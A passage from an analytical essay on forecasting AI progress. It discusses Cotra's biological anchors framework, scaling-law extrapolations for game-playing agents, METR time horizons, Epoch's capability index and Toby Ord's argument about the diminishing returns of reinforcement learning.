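F is the FLOPs the model uses per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person has in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train the model. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience in each data point. It reflects how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it performs better than a slightly different model.

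The value of F is based on an estimate of the human brain's computation. Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOPs per second and that a transformative model would need ten times as much. At about 30 FLOPs per parameter per second, such a model would have around 3×10^14 parameters.

If F is proportional to P, compute C grows as P^(1+α), so the best model size grows as C^(1/(1+α)). Cotra uses an α of 0.8 in a worked example, which gives an allocation exponent of 0.56, between Hoffmann's 0.50 and Kaplan's 0.73.

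The example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra assumes 3×10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOPs per subjective second and a horizon of one hour:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOPs

The formula in her report uses 10^11 as the parameter count, but the printed result requires 3×10^9. At her assumed price, the training run would have cost about $200 million in 2020.

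Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers three ranges:

| Horizon | Median horizon length | Median training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3×10^34 |
| Long | About 1 year | 10^38 |

Her argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution may have produced that ability by selecting among animals over generations that lasted months or years. A shorter horizon might be enough if human feedback can reward behaviour whose benefits come later. OpenAI's Dota agent, for example, played 20-minute games well with a horizon of about two minutes.

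A task may also combine skills with different horizons. In one of Cotra's simple models, a share q of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remaining data goes to the next shortest, and so on. No experiment with agents has measured q, and the average horizon ranges from 15 minutes if q is 0.8 to 4.4 years if q is 0.2, about 150,000 times as long.

### What the results from games change

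The exponents Hilton and colleagues found for games cover the same range as earlier measurements for language and images, which supports Cotra's use of one kind of power law for both. But they consider their measurements too imprecise for an extrapolation as long as hers.

The published exponents for StarPilot give compute forecasts that differ by more than a factor of a million when extrapolated from an agent with a million parameters to one with 3×10^14. The larger model has 3×10^8 times as many parameters, and compute grows as model size to the power 1/a, where a is the allocation exponent. Compute must therefore grow by a factor of about 10^13 with Hilton's highest exponent for the game, 0.65, and by about 2×10^19 with Zheng's 0.44.

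The coefficient adds a separate uncertainty. Even with the correct exponent, a forecaster who used the coefficient from MNIST instead of the one from Dota 2 would underestimate the compute for a given model size by a factor of about 2,000.

Hilton and colleagues see such gaps as compatible with Cotra's horizon multiplier. But in their MNIST experiment, only part of the data requirement grew with the horizon, so multiplying the whole requirement by the horizon length can overstate the total. They don't know whether the fixed part is negligible in any realistic task. Cotra's effective horizon also covers sparse and noisy rewards, which the experiment didn't include.

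### Revisions and criticism

Hoffmann's finding that data should grow in proportion to model size raised the compute estimate in Cotra's framework in 2022. In a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times as large as existing ones would need ten times as much compute as Cotra's exponent of 0.8 implied. nostalgebraist replied that this lengthens the framework's timeline even though the finding makes training more efficient. The framework fixes the model's size in advance by comparison with the brain, so it doesn't account for reaching the same ability with a smaller model. He also noted that Cotra had already given substantial probability to an exponent of 1 or more.

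In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI to earlier dates, with a probability of 15 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative and a greater chance that short-horizon training would be enough.

Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces the main error in Cotra's forecast to its assumption about algorithmic progress, which is separate from the scaling law. Cotra assumed, largely from one study of image classifiers, that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Later estimates put the improvement at about 200 per cent. Together with growth in computing power, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

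The choice of horizon can shift a forecast by years if the forecaster has to pick just one. The medians for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of 10^7. Effective compute would take nearly 13 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, and about 7 years at 10.7-fold. Alexander argues that the choice hardly affects the forecast because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, which is true of Cotra's weighted average but not of a forecast based on a single horizon.

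Other critics reject the method as well as the numbers. In *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin (linkpost)*, Lin questions whether the architectures of 2022 could reach general intelligence at any scale. If they couldn't, the formula would not give a date even with the right exponent. In *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a forecaster reports that equally reasonable assumptions in a separate study gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart, so that study focused on possible pathways instead of a single estimate.

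### How well the laws have predicted larger runs

Tests of much shorter extrapolations show how far a forecaster can trust a fit. The table lists the main tests for agents and world models, with Chinchilla for comparison.

| Study | Quantity forecast | Distance beyond the fit | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Best size of a language model | Nearly 200× compute | 40 to 70 billion parameters | A model with 70 billion beat one with 280 billion |
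| Pearce and colleagues | World-model loss | 10× compute | Extrapolated frontier | Slightly worse |
| *GAIA-1* | Driving-model loss | More than 20× compute | Extrapolated curve | Close match in a plot |
| Besnier and colleagues | Driving-video loss | 8× parameters | 0.0753 | 0.0781 |
| *RoboJEPA* | Prediction error on real robot arms | Up to about 10× compute | Extrapolated curve | Average miss of 0.0006 |
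| Tuyls and colleagues | Loss when imitating a NetHack program | 6.6× compute | Extrapolated curve | Almost exact match |
| Tuyls and colleagues | NetHack return | 1.5× and 3× compute | Extrapolated curve | Somewhat better in both runs |
| Fu and colleagues | Data needed for a given return | Up to 2× updates per step and network width | Fitted formula | Average miss of 18% |
| Zheng and colleagues | StarPilot Elo | 10× compute | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 |
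| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax Elo | 10× compute | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | StarPilot Elo | 100× compute | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax Elo | 100× compute | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 |
| Khatri and colleagues | Language model's pass rate | 2× compute | Extrapolated S-curve | Close match |
| He and colleagues | Tool-using model's success rate | 4× compute | 51.7% | 51.3% |

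The fits have predicted results well up to about ten times the fitted compute. Most misses are small, and they go in both directions. The only reinforcement-learning tests beyond that range are Zheng's two runs at a hundred times the fitted compute, and both scored about 80 Elo points below the prediction. Those runs used 10^19 FLOPs, twelve orders of magnitude less than Cotra's median estimate for the short horizon.

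The record probably also looks better than it should, because researchers can test a law only after finding a regular curve. The RoboJEPA team's first encoder produced no curve to extrapolate, so that failure doesn't appear in the table as a missed forecast.

Half of the tests concern loss, prediction error, data needs or model size rather than how well an agent does its task. None of the others forecast when an agent would first succeed at something every smaller agent had failed to do.

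### From a rating to a capability

A performance law can predict how often a newer agent will beat an older one, but little about what new abilities it will have. Suppose the compute used to train a StarPilot agent grows fivefold each year. At 241 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, the agent's rating rises by 241 × log₁₀(5), or about 168 points a year. That gives odds of 10^(168/400), or about 2.6 to 1, so next year's agent should beat this year's on about 72.5 per cent of levels, counting ties as half a win.

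Even that figure depends on the line staying straight. If gains continued at the slower rate seen between Zheng's two largest budgets, next year's agent would win about 69 per cent of StarPilot levels and 60 per cent of Craftax levels.

We can't tell from the forecast whether the new agent can do any task that the old one can't. The new agent might win by destroying one more enemy per level, or by finishing levels that the old agent never finished. The rating is the same in both cases, although only the second would count as a new capability.

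A forecaster also has to assume that nothing changes except compute. This assumption is especially weak for a forecast over several years, since the largest error in the biological anchors forecast was its estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress. A fit made in 2026 can at most predict what 2026 methods would achieve with more compute.

The fits for games also don't cover transfer, the use of what an agent learned in one task to learn another, because each agent started from scratch. One view Cotra describes is that a model trained to predict large amounts of text or video might need very little extra training to do long tasks. If this is right, an agent trained from scratch would need far more experience than a pre-trained one, and a coefficient from StarPilot would be badly misleading for forecasts about pre-trained agents.

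The supply of environments and demonstrations, rather than compute, may also limit progress. StarPilot's program can generate almost unlimited new levels, but people have to build realistic work environments or record robot demonstrations. The experiments with tool-using models and robots suggest that a developer with ten times the compute but no new environments might fall well short of a forecast based on compute alone.

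To forecast success from a law fitted to loss, we also need to estimate how success depends on loss. In RoboJEPA's obstacle task, models with lower prediction error did not always plan better. Success rates are easy to interpret, but they flatten near a ceiling that early results may not reveal.

### Forecasts from trends over time

Forecasters now often avoid these steps by plotting the performance of the best available systems against their release dates. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Unlike an Elo rating, it refers to actual work, mostly in software. It also differs in meaning from Cotra's horizon.

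In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The growth rate depends on which models the trend includes:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
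| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The last column is calculated from the doubling times. After two years, the horizons on the fastest and slowest trends would differ by a factor of about 22, so the forecast depends on the choice of starting date much as a scaling-law forecast depends on the exponent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A forecast about week-long tasks therefore extrapolates beyond the range METR can measure reliably. A model also fails about half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, which is too often for many jobs.

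The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* and its earlier data. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. As with a rise of 168 Elo points, a forecaster can't tell from a 14-point rise alone which tasks an agent will be able to do.

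Both trends include algorithmic progress, new data and higher spending, which the scaling fits hold fixed. The trends are therefore better suited to predicting what the best system will do next year if the industry carries on as before. But they don't show what a tenfold larger run would achieve or what would happen if spending stopped growing, which a scaling law is meant to predict.

### How much reinforcement learning buys

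Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning, one of the contributors to these trends, will soon contribute less. He uses charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, o1's share of correct answers rose from about 20 to 80 per cent when it used 100 times as much compute to answer, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, shows a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a similar range.

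The same numbers can be compared with those for games. Going from 20 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16. Spread over four tenfold increases in compute, that gain equals about 120 Elo points per tenfold increase, half of StarPilot's 241. The comparison is rough because the slope also depends on how the problems or levels vary in difficulty.

Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used about 100 times more pre-training compute. He treats that jump as equivalent to 1,000 times more inference compute, and therefore to a million times more reinforcement learning. The estimate is sensitive to the conversion from pre-training to inference compute, for which he cites Jones among others. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, 100 times the training compute would replace only about 225 times the search,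 and Ord's method would then give a factor of about 50,000.

Ord's economic argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. When reinforcement learning cost only 1 per cent as much as pre-training, making it ten times larger raised the total training cost by about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025 and that other companies were close. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from cheap increases in reinforcement learning, after which most gains would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

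Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making long answers useful, but questions both the 10,000-fold figure and whether the inference cost will last. It objects that OpenAI removed the compute values from the charts and that the slopes are based on few data points. The first objection is weaker, because Ord also reproduces a version of the o1 chart with relative compute values.

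Epoch AI argues more convincingly that a better algorithm can change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy more than twice as much with the best method as with GRPO, a widely used method. These runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so they don't show that the slope for o1's successors has doubled. If it had, reinforcement learning would match Ord's slope for longer answers, and 100 times the compute would be enough for the jump from 20 to 80 per cent.

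Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year. To solve about 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

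The record since then doesn't settle the dispute. Epoch's index rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, slightly faster than its trend, so progress has not slowed on that measure. But Ord had allowed for another jump or two, and the index doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, pre-training and longer answers. A direct test would require knowing how much compute companies use for each, which they mostly keep confidential.
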